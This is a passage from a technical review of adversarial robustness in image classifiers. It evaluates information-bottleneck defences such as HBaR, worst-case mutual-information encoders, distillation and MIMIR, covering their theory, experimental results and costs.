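The networks in these experiments had obfuscated gradients, meaning that plain PGD misses perturbations that a better search finds. The gradient can vanish when a network is extremely confident, lead the attack to a poor local maximum of the loss, or change from one step to the next because of random noise.

Several checks can expose the problem. Accuracy should fall to chance once the perturbation budget is large enough to erase the image. More steps and restarts should make little difference after a certain point. The same attack should reduce an undefended network's accuracy to about zero; otherwise it is too weak to judge a defence. Gradient-free attacks should not do better than gradient-based ones. Classifier B in the earlier AutoAttack table would fail this last check, because its accuracy was lower under the gradient-free Square attack than under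 either form of PGD. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) cites Square as a reason to trust AutoAttack scores, since obfuscated gradients cannot hinder an attack that never uses them.

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises a checklist that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019. The checklist requires adaptive attacks, a diverse set of attacks and proof that each attack has converged. AutoAttack automates much of this, but not the adaptive attacks.

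Passing every check does not prove that a classifier is robust. A failed attack doesn't rule out the existence of a successful perturbation, so every measured robust accuracy is an upper limit. The best CEB network's 15.8% is above both chance and the undefended networks' zero, but Korshunova and colleagues say that part of the variation between seeds may come from imperfect attacks. Square is also limited to a fixed number of queries and isn't tailored to the defence. An adaptive attacker would study the loss and the noise, choose an objective that doesn't flatten out, and average the gradient over many random draws.

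*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, mainly uses the one-step attack and PGD rather than the stricter AutoAttack, which pushed nearly all undefended networks below 10% accuracy. That may be reasonable for ranking ordinary networks, but the main question about a proposed defence is whether it avoids this collapse.

### HSIC instead of noise

Wang and colleagues proposed a bottleneck in 2021 that needs no noise. Their method, HSIC bottleneck as regulariser (HBaR), adds two kernel-based terms for each layer $Z_j$ to the usual loss $L$:

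$$L + \sum_j \Big[\lambda_x\,\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z_j) - \lambda_y\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Y,Z_j)\Big].$$

The $\lambda_x$ term weakens the features' dependence on the image, and the $\lambda_y$ term strengthens their dependence on the label. HBaR can also be combined with adversarial training, where $L$ uses the attacked images but the HSIC terms still use the unmodified ones.

Wang and colleagues offer a theorem about how far an attack can move the output. It covers a network with a single output $h(x)$, as in a two-class problem. They assume that the network's functions are continuous and bounded, that the kernels can approximate any such function, and that the pixels are independent Gaussian variables with variance $\sigma^2$. For $d$ input numbers and a budget $\epsilon$, the theorem states that

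$$\mathbb{E}\,|h(X+\delta)-h(X)| \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon\, d\, M_Z\sqrt{-2\log w(\epsilon)}}{\sigma M_F M_G}\,\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z) + o(\epsilon).$$

The constants $M$ are limits on the sizes of the functions involved, $w$ is any function that goes to zero with $\epsilon$, and $o(\epsilon)$ is a remainder that shrinks faster than $\epsilon$.

The proof starts from a result that HSIC limits the covariance between functions of the image and functions of the features. For Gaussian inputs, Stein's identity turns the covariance between a pixel and the output into an average slope:

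$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_i, h(X)) = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

A low HSIC therefore means a small average slope for every pixel, so, according to the proof, a small perturbation can change the output only slightly.

That conclusion does not follow, so the published proof does not establish the theorem. The argument limits the absolute value of the average slope, but the theorem requires a limit on the average absolute slope, which can be much larger because positive and negative slopes cancel in the average. For a single Gaussian input centred on zero and the output $h(x)=\cos(kx)$, the average slope is zero for every $k$, but the curve gets steeper without limit as $k$ grows.

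Even a correct version of the bound would guarantee little for real images. It would limit only the average change in output, and only for very small budgets. With every $M$ and $\sigma$ set to 1 and $w(\epsilon)=\epsilon$, the factor multiplying HSIC is about 250 for a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255. An output between −1 and 1 can change by at most 2, so the bound would be informative only for an HSIC below 0.008. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real inputs may not be Gaussian and that their claim is not general enough.

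### Small gains with adversarial training, unclear ones without

Wang and colleagues added HBaR to three forms of adversarial training: Mądry and colleagues' PGD version; TRADES, which penalises differences between the predictions for an image and its attacked version; and MART, which gives more weight to misclassified images. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, averaged over five runs.

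| Training method and network | Without HBaR | With HBaR |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, ResNet-18 | 43.42% | 44.46% |
| TRADES, ResNet-18 | 49.38% | 49.43% |
| MART, ResNet-18 | 47.97% | 48.21% |
| PGD, WideResNet-28-10 | 47.25% | 47.60% |
| TRADES, WideResNet-28-10 | 52.71% | 53.53% |
| MART, WideResNet-28-10 | 45.48% | 46.99% |

All six differences are positive, but the largest is 1.5 percentage points. The difference for TRADES on ResNet-18 is smaller than the variation between runs.

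These gains appeared only with both HBaR terms and well-chosen weights. When Wang and colleagues trained the wider network using TRADES and only the compression term, which penalises dependence on the image, robust accuracy dropped to 45.33%, more than seven points below TRADES without HBaR. With only the label term it was 51.50%, also below plain TRADES.

Without adversarial training, the best HBaR network kept 34.85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD. This result depends heavily on the weight $\lambda_x$. Wang and colleagues report AutoAttack results only as a curve over several perturbation budgets, and they call the gain without adversarial training modest. In the table, $\lambda_y$ is 0.05 in every row except the first, and HSIC is measured at the last hidden layer and reported on the paper's own scale.

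| $\lambda_x$ | HSIC with the image | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No HSIC terms | 3.45 | 95.32% | 8.57% |
| 0.004 | 30.12 | 95.45% | 5.23% |
| 0.005 | 11.56 | 95.44% | 23.73% |
| 0.006 | 6.07 | 95.35% | 34.85% |
| 0.007 | 4.81 | 95.13% | 15.80% |
| 0.008 | 4.44 | 95.13% | 8.43% |
| 0.01 | 4.09 | 92.33% | 2.90% |

Weaker dependence on the image is not enough for robustness. Accuracy under attack peaks at an HSIC of 6.07 and collapses as HSIC falls further. The network without HSIC terms has the lowest HSIC of all and is not robust. It scores 8.57% under attack, but Korshunova and colleagues' stronger attacks reduced similar undefended networks to zero, which is a reason for caution about all the accuracies under attack in this column.

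### Should the features hold more information instead?

A year before HBaR, a different group had proposed the opposite. Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, train an encoder $g$ without labels so that its features keep as much information as possible under attack:

$$\max_g \min_{X'} I(X';g(X')).$$

Here $X'$ denotes the images after an attacker has changed each by at most the budget. Zhu and colleagues define the representation's vulnerability as the difference between the information without an attack and the information in this worst case.

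They prove that some worst-case information is necessary. With $K$ equally likely classes, any classifier that uses these features satisfies

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{I_{\text{worst}} + 1}{\log_2 K},$$

with the information in bits. For ten classes and no worst-case information, the limit is 30%. Among the adversarially trained networks that Zhu and colleagues examined, the highest estimate for the final scores was about 1.56 bits, which gives a limit of 77%. The robust networks actually kept around 50%.

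Zhu and colleagues tested the objective on CIFAR-10 with PGD at 8/255. They trained an encoder, then a small classifier on its features. With an ordinary classifier, accuracy under attack was 14.06%, compared with 0.22% for an encoder that maximised information without an attacker. With an adversarially trained classifier, the figures were 31.52% and 15.08%. Adversarial training of the whole network with labels gave 40.50%. They say their results are not enough for strongly robust models, and they did not use AutoAttack, which appeared in the same year.

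The true mutual information is infinite or constant for most deterministic networks, so Zhu and colleagues also need a substitute. They use a neural estimator, a second network trained to distinguish matching pairs of images and features from mismatched ones. Their objective therefore rewards features that this second network can still match to the attacked image.

The two proposals can be compatible because one sets a maximum on information and the other a minimum. Features satisfy both if they hold only the 3.3 bits needed to identify one of ten classes and keep those bits under attack. The proposals differ on information that survives an attack but is unrelated to the label. In the earlier example of cats and dogs on light or dark backgrounds, a bottleneck with labels discards the background, but when an encoder is trained without labels there is reason to keep it, since a later task may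 need it.

Limiting how much information features keep about the input doesn't make a classifier robust on its own, and neither does preserving that information under attack. Features that record only the background may keep their one bit of information under every permitted attack, but they are useless for telling cats from dogs. If features record only the animal, they are fully compressed, but they still fail if a small perturbation switches "cat" to "dog". MIMIR penalises almost the same quantity that Zhu and colleagues maximise, and relies on its reconstruction loss to keep the useful information.

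### Bottleneck defences in 2025 and 2026

Among recent work, the distillation methods have the clearest AutoAttack results. In distillation, a small student network learns from a larger teacher. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues, 2026) builds on information bottleneck distillation (IBD), which Kuang and colleagues introduced in 2023. The student trains on attacked images and learns to predict the class probabilities of an adversarially trained teacher, which stands in for keeping information about the label. It also learns to match the teacher's internal features, which stands in for compression. No part of the loss estimates mutual information.

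Takahashi and colleagues add a second teacher, trained on clean images only. In their joint version, this raised natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 83.25% to 84.02% and left robust accuracy almost unchanged. They also compare their method with earlier ones under AutoAttack:

| Method | Bottleneck? | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | No | 47.76% | 25.48% |
| TRADES | No | 49.75% | 24.94% |
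| HBaR | Yes | 49.75% | 25.25% |
| InfoAT (adversarial training with a bottleneck) | Yes | 49.78% | 25.52% |
| RSLAD (distillation) | No | 51.49% | 28.39% |
| IBD | Yes | 51.78% | 29.04% |
| Joint distillation with two teachers | Yes | 51.89% | 28.79% |

HBaR and InfoAT are within 0.6 points of TRADES on both datasets. Distillation brings a larger gain, and RSLAD achieves most of that gain without a bottleneck. Takahashi and colleagues reproduced IBD but do not specify which other methods they re-ran, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. They also cite earlier findings that adversarial training is the source of robustness in such methods, and that distillation passes this robustness on to the student.

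Other recent defences resemble the early ones more closely. *Robust Representation Learning for Spiking Neural Networks based on Conditional Information Bottleneck* (Zha, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses a loss much like CEB's, with a learned mean and variance for each class and no adversarial training. It lists three attacks: the one-step attack, PGD with seven steps, and a similar iterative attack without a random start. It does not list AutoAttack or any attack that works without gradients. This matters especially for spiking networks, because their neurons send on/off signals that have no useful derivative. A gradient-based attack must use a smooth approximation instead, and a poor approximation can make a weak network look robust.

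*Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?* (2025) presents an information bottleneck method for learning from data with wrong labels. It argues that the method inherits VIB's robustness in theory, then tests it on attacked images. Given the MNIST results of Korshunova and colleagues, inheriting VIB's robustness is a weak argument for the method unless tests with strong attacks support it.

*Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers* (2026) applies the idea to radio signals and rounds continuous features to the nearest entries in a finite list. The exact gradient of this rounding is zero almost everywhere, so an attack that relied on it would fail even if the classifier were fragile. A fair test therefore needs an approximate gradient or an attack that uses no gradient.

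## How does MIMIR pretrain a vision model?

MIMIR moves the information bottleneck from training with labels to pretraining without them. Xiaoyun Xu, Shujian Yu, Zhuoran Liu and Stjepan Picek first posted the method in December 2023. It adds the information penalty to the adversarial MAE, a masked autoencoder that receives attacked images and must reconstruct the clean ones. Xu and Picek had presented the adversarial MAE as a conference poster that year.

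Xu, Yu and colleagues presented the final paper in February 2026 at NDSS, a network and system security conference. They argue that defences developed for other networks are often poorly suited to vision transformers. Their examples are Generalist, which trains separate learners for clean and attacked images and merges their weights, and DBAT, which treats the attacked images of each class as a separate class. Both change how a classifier learns from labelled images, whereas MIMIR keeps ordinary adversarial training for that stage and changes the starting weights.

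### One training step

For a ViT-S on ImageNet, one update of the weights goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of 2,048 images, randomly cropped and flipped, without labels.
2. Cut each image into 196 patches and choose 49 at random to stay visible.
3. Add random noise within the budget and run the autoencoder once. Compute the gradient of the reconstruction error with respect to the visible pixels, move every visible pixel value in the direction that raises the error, and clip the result to the budget.
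4. Run the encoder $f_e$ on the visible patches of the attacked image $x+\delta$ to get the features $z$.
5. Fill the gaps with mask tokens and run the decoder $f_d$ to get a reconstruction $x_{re}$.
6. Compute the squared error between the reconstruction and the clean image, and add $\lambda$ times the dependence between the attacked images and their features.
7. Update the weights of the encoder and decoder to lower this sum.

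Xu and colleagues write the objective in two parts:

$$L_{\text{adv}} = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L_{\text{mse}}\big(f_d(f_e(x+\delta)),\,x\big), \qquad \min_\theta\; L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda\, I(x+\delta;z).$$

MIMIR uses the min-max problem of adversarial training with a different loss. The attack maximises only the reconstruction error. Training then minimises both the reconstruction error and the penalty, using the perturbation the attack found.

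The squared error $L_{\text{mse}}$ makes the features useful. Xu and colleagues see pairing an attacked input with a clean target as a way to make the task harder than plain masked pretraining. Earlier work had found that hiding more of the main object teaches a model more discriminative features, and they expect perturbing the input to have a similar effect. They still choose the hidden patches uniformly at random, because if the whole object were hidden, the model would have no basis for reconstructing it.

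If the error counts only hidden patches, as in the original masked autoencoder, the features can retain traces of the attack without increasing the error, as long as the predictions for those patches stay accurate. Only the penalty $\lambda I(x+\delta;z)$ in the loss discourages such traces, and it also discourages information about the clean content.

In practice, Xu and colleagues use HSIC for $I$, a kernel measure of how closely similarities among features follow similarities among images. They apply it to the attacked image $x+\delta$ because the encoder computes its features $z$ from that image. By the data processing inequality, $I(x;z) \le I(x+\delta;z)$, so they penalise an upper bound on $I(x;z)$.

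### Why the attack targets reconstruction

During pretraining, Xu and colleagues use attacks that raise the model's reconstruction error. An ordinary attack raises the cross-entropy, but computing that requires a true label and a classifier's predicted probabilities. Neither is available here because pretraining uses no labels and the model has no classification layer, so it outputs only a reconstructed image.

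The attack can change only the visible patches, which contain 37,632 of the image's 150,528 pixel values. The hidden patches never enter the encoder, so changing them would not affect the prediction. The attack backpropagates the error on the hidden patches through the decoder and encoder to the visible pixels. The resulting gradient shows whether to raise or lower each visible pixel value to make the model reconstruct the hidden patches less accurately.

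Such a perturbation need not resemble one that fools a classifier. It might make the model predict the wrong texture for a dog's coat while the features still indicate a dog. Conversely, a change that makes a classifier label the dog a wolf might barely affect the squared error. Pretraining therefore prepares the model for a related attack, and fine-tuning has to prepare it for attacks on the classifier.

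In *AEMIM*, Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead attack the encoder's features during pretraining, because they found that attacking the reconstruction loss impeded the main pretraining task. On CIFAR-10, however, Xu and colleagues obtained better classifiers from an adversarial MAE than from a plain one. Attacking reconstruction is therefore workable in at least one setting, but it may not be the best choice.

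### Two versions of the attack

The preprint contains an inconsistency about what the attack maximises. In the equation above, it is the error between the reconstruction and the clean image $x$. In the algorithm box, it is the error between the reconstruction and the attacked image:

$$\delta \leftarrow \arg\max_{\delta}\; L_{\text{mse}}(x+\delta,\; x_{re}).$$

Whether the error is measured against the clean image or the attacked one could matter. Suppose a visible pixel has a clean value of 120 and the model predicts 118 whatever the attacker does. The squared error against the clean image is always 4, but the attacker can raise the error against the attacked image to 100 by moving the pixel to 128, without changing the model's prediction. Such an attack would increase the error partly by changing the target, which would make the perturbations less useful for training.

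The equation and the algorithm box are equivalent if the error counts only hidden patches and the perturbation changes only visible ones, because the attacked and clean images are then identical wherever the error is measured. Xu and colleagues say that the decoder reconstructs the invisible patches and that they attack only the visible ones, which fits this reading. They also describe the attack as maximising the loss against the clean image, so the equation is more likely to describe the method correctly, and the algorithm box probably uses loose notation.

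The box also omits the mask, which has to be the same in the attack and in the training pass that follows. A new random mask would leave only about 12 of the 49 attacked patches visible to the encoder.

### Settings

Pretraining lasts 800 epochs, with the learning rate rising gradually over the first 40. The attack takes a single step of 10/255 within a budget of 8/255. A step larger than the budget makes sense because the attack starts from random noise, which can move a pixel value in the wrong direction. For example, if the attack should raise a red value of 120 but the noise first lowers it to 113, the step brings it to 123, which is within the budget. If the noise instead raises it to 123, the step takes it to 133 and clipping brings it back to 128.

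If the starting noise is uniform, about 62% of pixel values end at the edge of the budget, and every value ends at least 2/255 from its clean value in the direction of the attack, unless it reaches the limit of the valid pixel range. Xu and colleagues also tried ten smaller steps with an adversarial MAE. These take more compute, but accuracy under attack after fine-tuning was half a point lower than with one step.

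The decoder has only two transformer layers of width 128. The ViT-S encoder has 12 layers of width 384, with about 50 times as many weights in total across those layers. Patches are 16 pixels wide on ImageNet, 4 on Tiny-ImageNet (100,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes) and only 2 on CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 image therefore has 256 patches, more than a much larger ImageNet photograph.

Patch size has a large effect on accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a ViT-S reached 88.11% natural accuracy and 56.63% accuracy under PGD attack with 2-pixel patches, 84.40% and 51.08% with 4-pixel patches, and 77.57% and 34.60% with 8-pixel patches. Comparing MIMIR with another defence on CIFAR-10 is fair only if both use the same patch size.

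Xu and colleagues also add images generated by a diffusion model to the training data. They use 5 million for CIFAR-10 (100 times the size of its original training set), 1 million for Tiny-ImageNet, and none for ImageNet. This extra data is another difference to check when comparing results.

### How large can the penalty be?

Xu and colleagues tried three values of the weight $\lambda$ on a small model and chose 0.00001. The HSIC penalty cannot exceed this weight.

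For pixel values between 0 and 1, the reconstruction error would equal the largest possible penalty, 0.00001, only if the model predicted the hidden three quarters of an image with a typical error of $\sqrt{0.00001} \approx 0.003$ per value, or 0.8 on the scale from 0 to 255. A more plausible error of 25 on that scale gives a squared error of about 0.0096, which is 960 times the maximum penalty. If the training code standardises the pixel values, as is common, the squared error is larger still.

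HSIC can be far below its maximum of 1. It was about 0.002 for the batch of 512 completely dissimilar images in the earlier example, which makes the penalty 0.00000002. The matrix-based measure can reach 9 bits for a batch of that size, so at the same weight its maximum penalty is nine times that of HSIC, but still tiny compared with the reconstruction error.

These limits depend on dividing by $N^2$ in the HSIC formula, where $N$ is the number of images in the batch. Without that division, the bound for 512 images would be 262,144 times higher, and the penalty could in principle reach 2.6, enough to dominate the loss. A reimplementation of MIMIR needs to match this scaling as well as $\lambda$, because the same $\lambda$ can make the penalty negligible or overwhelming depending on the scaling.

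The HSIC penalty could affect training even though its value is small. Training follows the slope of the loss, and a small term can have a steep slope if the kernel is narrow, because slight changes in the features then change their similarities a lot. The penalty could also favour one solution over another that reconstructs equally well. Training for 800 epochs on ImageNet takes about half a million updates, so even a small effect has time to accumulate. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.001 still limits the penalty to 0.001, yet it clearly lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, which suggests that small penalties can influence training. But at the weight Xu and colleagues chose, the reconstruction error makes up nearly all of the loss, and only a comparison with and without the penalty can show whether the penalty matters.

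### From pretraining to a classifier

After pretraining, a new classification layer replaces the decoder, as with a plain masked autoencoder. The whole model is then fine-tuned with ordinary adversarial training, using an attack that raises the classification loss.

| | Pretraining | Fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet | Fine-tuning on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | No | Yes | Yes |
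| Patches the encoder sees | 25% | All | All |
| Attack raises | Reconstruction error | Classification loss | Classification loss |
| Attack steps | 1 | 10 | 1, or 2 in the longer runs |
| Budget | 8/255 | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Epochs | 800 | 100 | 100, or 300 in the longer runs |

On ImageNet, the budget in pretraining is twice that in fine-tuning and testing. The longer runs, which Xu and colleagues compare with the best earlier results, use two steps of the automatic form of PGD from AutoAttack. One-step fine-tuning takes less compute but risks catastrophic overfitting, a failure that Mądry and colleagues saw, in which a model resists only the one-step attack. This happened to an adversarial MAE in the ImageNet experiments, and two-step fine-tuning fixed it.

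During fine-tuning, each layer's learning rate is 65% of that of the layer above it, so the rate for the first of the 12 transformer layers is about 0.6% of the rate for the classification layer. The early layers are therefore likely to stay closer to their pretrained weights, which makes the quality of those weights more important.

The overall learning rate also matters. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a MIMIR-pretrained ViT-T on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs, the masked autoencoder's default rate of 0.0005 gave 76.30% natural accuracy and 47.60% under ten-step PGD. A rate of 0.05 raised these figures to 85.12% and 50.30%. Both runs started from the same kind of pretrained encoder, so a badly tuned second stage can hide much of what a model can do.

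MIMIR still depends on adversarial training. Pretraining on attacked images gives the classifier a better start, but the classifier must then learn to label attacked images correctly. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that MIMIR cannot completely avoid the drawbacks of adversarial training, such as the computation it requires.

### Swin and ConvNeXt

A plain vision transformer suits masked pretraining because it accepts a sequence of any length, so the trainer can remove the hidden patches. Xu and colleagues noted in an early version of the preprint that MIMIR could not yet handle networks that process an image as a grid at several resolutions. They later adapted it to two such networks, the Swin transformer and ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network.

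Swin divides the image into small windows, and patches exchange information only within their window. Random masking leaves some windows with many visible patches and others with few or none, but GPUs work efficiently only on groups of equal size. The adaptation packs visible patches from several windows into equal-sized groups. Within each group, it blocks attention between patches from different windows, so the result is the same as processing each window separately.

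Masking causes a different problem in ConvNeXt, because a convolution slides a filter over the whole grid. If the hidden patches are blank, the filter mixes blank and visible values at every border. Each layer with a filter seven positions wide would also spread visible content three positions further into the hidden areas, so little of the mask would remain after a few layers. Sparse convolution avoids this by computing outputs only at visible positions and leaving the hidden ones out of the sum. The same filter weights work in an ordinary convolution for fine-tuning on complete images.

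The same loss works for both networks because it requires only a reconstruction and a set of features. The adaptations let researchers test whether MIMIR's benefit depends on the plain transformer design, but they add code that a standard masked autoencoder doesn't need.

### What it costs

Xu and colleagues measured training times on four Nvidia A6000 GPUs. For a ViT-S on ImageNet, one epoch took 275.5 seconds with MIMIR, 269.6 seconds with a plain masked autoencoder and 2,251.7 seconds with ten-step adversarial training. The totals below are these times multiplied by the number of epochs.

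| Training on ImageNet | Epochs | ViT-S | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain masked autoencoder | 800 | 60 hours | 109 hours |
| MIMIR pretraining | 800 | 61 hours | 113 hours |
| One-step adversarial training | 300 | 46 hours | 113 hours |
| Ten-step adversarial training | 300 | 188 hours | 451 hours |

An epoch of MIMIR takes about an eighth as long as an epoch of ten-step adversarial training, because the encoder processes a quarter of the patches and the attack takes one step instead of ten. For a ViT-S, MIMIR also uses less memory per GPU, 11.1 gigabytes compared with 12.5, even though its batches have twice as many images.

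MIMIR takes surprisingly little longer to pretrain than the plain masked autoencoder. Even a single attack step should roughly double the computation in each update, yet the measured time rises by only 2% for ViT-S and 4% for ViT-B. Xu and colleagues attribute this to using a single attack step. If the GPUs were idle while images loaded, the extra computation could have filled that time, but this doesn't easily explain the result for ViT-B, which took nearly twice as long as ViT-S on the same images. The increase was larger on the other datasets, at 14% on CIFAR-10 and 21% on Tiny-ImageNet for ViT-S. On a machine where computation is the bottleneck, pretraining with MIMIR could take close to twice as long as with a plain masked autoencoder. For ViT-S that would be about 120 hours, still less than the 188 hours for ten-step training.

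Fine-tuning ViT-S on ImageNet for 100 epochs with a one-step attack adds about 15 hours to pretraining, for a total of 77. The times for one and ten steps suggest that the 300 epochs with a two-step attack would add roughly 60 hours instead, bringing the total to more than 120. On CIFAR-10, pretraining a ViT-S takes about four hours and ten-step fine-tuning takes another four. Together they take about as long as 200 epochs of ten-step adversarial training.

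Whether MIMIR saves time therefore depends on the alternative. It takes much less time than 300 epochs of ten-step adversarial training, but its 77 hours on ImageNet would be enough for about 500 epochs of one-step adversarial training from scratch. MIMIR compares better for someone who needs several classifiers, because they can all start from one pretrained encoder.

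## Does the theory show that less information means more robustness?

Xu and colleagues give two theoretical arguments for penalising $I(x+\delta;z)$, the information that the features $z$ hold about the attacked image. Some of the steps are correct, but neither argument shows that less information makes the finished classifier more robust. The first argument is a pair of bounds that relate this information to the labels a classifier gives. The second splits the information into a part about the clean image and a part about the perturbation. The abstract of their NDSS paper relies on the bounds to conclude that the information "should be constrained". *No Time to Spare* (Xu, 2025), the dissertation of MIMIR's first author, gives the same lemma and the same plot of the bounds.

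### Two labels for one image

A classifier $F$ trained on ordinary images labels both the attacked image and the reconstruction $x_{re}$ that the autoencoder makes from it. These labels are $A = F(x+\delta)$ and $B = F(x_{re})$, and $p$ is the probability that they differ. If the attack fools $F$ and the autoencoder removes the perturbation, $A$ is wrong and $B$ is right. Xu and colleagues therefore expect a good autoencoder to have a large $p$, and they try to show that a large $p$ goes with low information.

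They start with a lemma. $F$ computes $A$ from the attacked image. The encoder computes $z$ from the same image, the decoder computes $x_{re}$ from $z$, and $F$ computes $B$ from $x_{re}$. No step can add information, so by the data processing inequality

$$I(A;B) \le I(A;x_{re}) \le I(x+\delta;z).$$

Fano's inequality then limits how uncertain $A$ can be for someone who knows $B$. That person must first learn whether the labels differ, which takes at most $H_b(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ bits. If they do differ, the person must also learn which of the other $K-1$ classes $A$ is, which takes at most $\log_2(K-1)$ bits. Subtracting this uncertainty from the entropy of $A$ gives a lower bound:

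$$I(x+\delta;z) \;\ge\; H(A) - H_b(p) - p\log_2(K-1).$$

The upper bound uses the Hellman-Raviv inequality. It states that the best possible guesser has an error rate of at most half the remaining uncertainty in bits. For a fair coin and no clue, the uncertainty is 1 bit and the error rate is one half. Xu and colleagues treat $p$ as the error rate for guessing $A$ from the reconstruction, so that $2p \le H(A) - I(A;x_{re})$. They also assume that the lemma's steps lose almost no information, so that $I(A;x_{re}) \approx I(x+\delta;z)$. The result is

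$$I(x+\delta;z) \;\lesssim\; H(A) - 2p.$$

For ten equally likely classes, the bounds are as follows.

| Probability $p$ that the labels differ | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.32 bits | 3.32 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.74 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 0.9 | 0 bits | 1.52 bits |
| 1 | 0.15 bits | 1.32 bits |

Only the lower bound would justify a penalty. If training could push the information down to 1 bit, for example, the two labels would have to differ on at least 42% of images. Xu and colleagues use both bounds to predict that the information falls as the autoencoder learns to reconstruct clean images, and this prediction led them to add an information term to the loss.

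### Different labels need not be correct labels

Xu and colleagues do not apply their bounds to simple cases, but a few such cases are easy to work out. Suppose $F$ labels every clean image correctly and the ten classes are equally likely.

| Label after the attack | What the autoencoder returns | $p$ | Accuracy on reconstructions | $I(A;B)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random wrong class | The clean image | 1 | 100% | 0.15 bits |
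| The next class in the list | The clean image | 1 | 100% | 3.32 bits |
| The next class in the list | An image from two classes further on | 1 | 0% | 3.32 bits |
| A random wrong class | The same grey picture every time | 0.9 | 10% | 0 bits |
| A random wrong class | The attacked image, unchanged | 0 | 0% | 3.32 bits |
| The correct class (the attack fails) | The clean image | 0 | 100% | 3.32 bits |

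Accuracy can be perfect or zero whether $p$ is 1 or 0. The grey picture is the most awkward case. An encoder that ignores its input gives constant features, which are useless even though they have the lowest possible information and a $p$ of 0.9. Only the reconstruction loss prevents this outcome, and the bounds do not include that loss.

Applying Fano's inequality to the true label gives a result that points the other way. If a classifier that uses only $z$ is wrong on a share $q$ of attacked images, then

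$$I(x+\delta;z) \;\ge\; \log_2 K - H_b(q) - q\log_2(K-1).$$

By Fano's inequality, 50% accuracy under attack with ten classes requires at least 0.74 bits of information, 90% requires 2.54 and perfect accuracy requires 3.32. *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision* (2021) uses the same inequality to prove that an extra signal raises the upper bound on accuracy if it adds information about the true label to what the attacked image provides. The limit that Zhu and colleagues proved for worst-case information has the same form. The minimums for ten classes are tiny compared with the content of an image, so they don't rule out compression, but they give no reason for it either.

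*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) argues that discarding too much information can itself create a weakness. If features ignore most of what distinguishes a cat from a dog, someone can change the animal in the picture without changing the features. The paper proposes dividing the features into one part for classification and another for everything else, and training the network to remove information about the label from the second part. This encourages the classification part to use all the evidence about the class instead of the bare minimum.

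### Ten labels hold only 3.3 bits

The lower bound restricts $p$ only if the features hold less information than the label $A$, which has at most 3.32 bits for ten classes. Identifying one of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images takes 15.6 bits, and a cut from 15 bits to 10 would leave $p$ unrestricted because both are above 3.32. On ImageNet, the threshold is 9.97 bits for 1,000 classes, while identifying one of about 1.3 million training images takes 20.3. Since the true information is infinite or constant for most deterministic networks, training usually can't bring it below either threshold.

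Features with less than 3.32 bits would also carry too little information for the pretraining task. 3.32 bits is only enough to pick one of ten equally likely pictures, so the decoder could do little better than output one blurred average for each class. A model that reconstructs individual images must be far above the range where the lower bound constrains anything.

The upper bound assumes that the features are in this range. Since $A$ has at most 3.32 bits, $I(A;x_{re})$ is also at most 3.32 bits. The bound assumes that $I(x+\delta;z)$ is about the same, and therefore that the features hold no more than 3.32 bits about the whole image.

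The paper also misapplies the Hellman-Raviv inequality, which bounds the error of the best possible guess of $A$, not how often two labels differ. Suppose the attack always moves an image to the next class in the list, and the features record only the true class. The decoder draws one picture per class, which $F$ labels correctly. The two labels always differ, so $p = 1$, and the upper bound allows them to share at most 1.32 bits. But the attacked label is always the class after the reconstruction's label, so they share 3.32 bits. No information about $A$ has been lost, and the features hold exactly 3.32 bits, so the assumption is satisfied but the bound is false.

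Only the lemma and a lower bound hold, and the lower bound is too weak to be useful for realistic features. Even useful bounds on mutual information would not automatically apply to HSIC, which is what MIMIR actually penalises. HBaR's theorem does link HSIC to robustness, but its published proof has a gap.

### The classifier in the proof is not the one in use

The argument concerns a system that cleans an image and then passes the result to a fixed classifier. MIMIR's finished model is the encoder with a new classification layer. It never produces a reconstruction, so $p$ isn't defined for it.

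The argument also requires perturbations that fool $F$, whereas the pretraining attack raises the reconstruction error and may not change $F$'s label. When $F$ still labels the attacked image correctly, the ideal reconstruction has the same label, so $p$ should be 0. A large $p$ would then indicate failure, and could simply mean that the reconstructions are too blurred for a classifier trained on sharp photographs.

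Xu and colleagues confirmed experimentally that the pretrained encoder is not enough to make a classifier robust. They fine-tuned ViT-S models on clean images only, starting from either MIMIR or a plain masked autoencoder (MAE). After 50 epochs on CIFAR-10, both models had 95.95% natural accuracy, but under PGD their accuracy was 0.28% for MIMIR and 0.29% for MAE. On ImageNet, accuracy under PGD was 0.18% for MIMIR and 0.05% for MAE. After five epochs on CIFAR-10, it was 0.55% for MIMIR and 0.01% for MAE.

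Xu and colleagues say this is expected, because ordinary training on clean images teaches a model features that are easy to attack. Fine-tuning also changes the encoder, so these results do not directly measure how robust the features were after pretraining. A more direct test would freeze the encoder and train only the new classification layer. Still, if pretraining had lastingly removed the model's sensitivity to perturbations, some of the benefit should have survived five epochs of fine-tuning.

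### Splitting the information

Xu and colleagues' other argument does not involve labels. They assume that the clean image and the perturbation are independent, and write

$$I(x+\delta;z) = I(x;z) + I(\delta;z).$$

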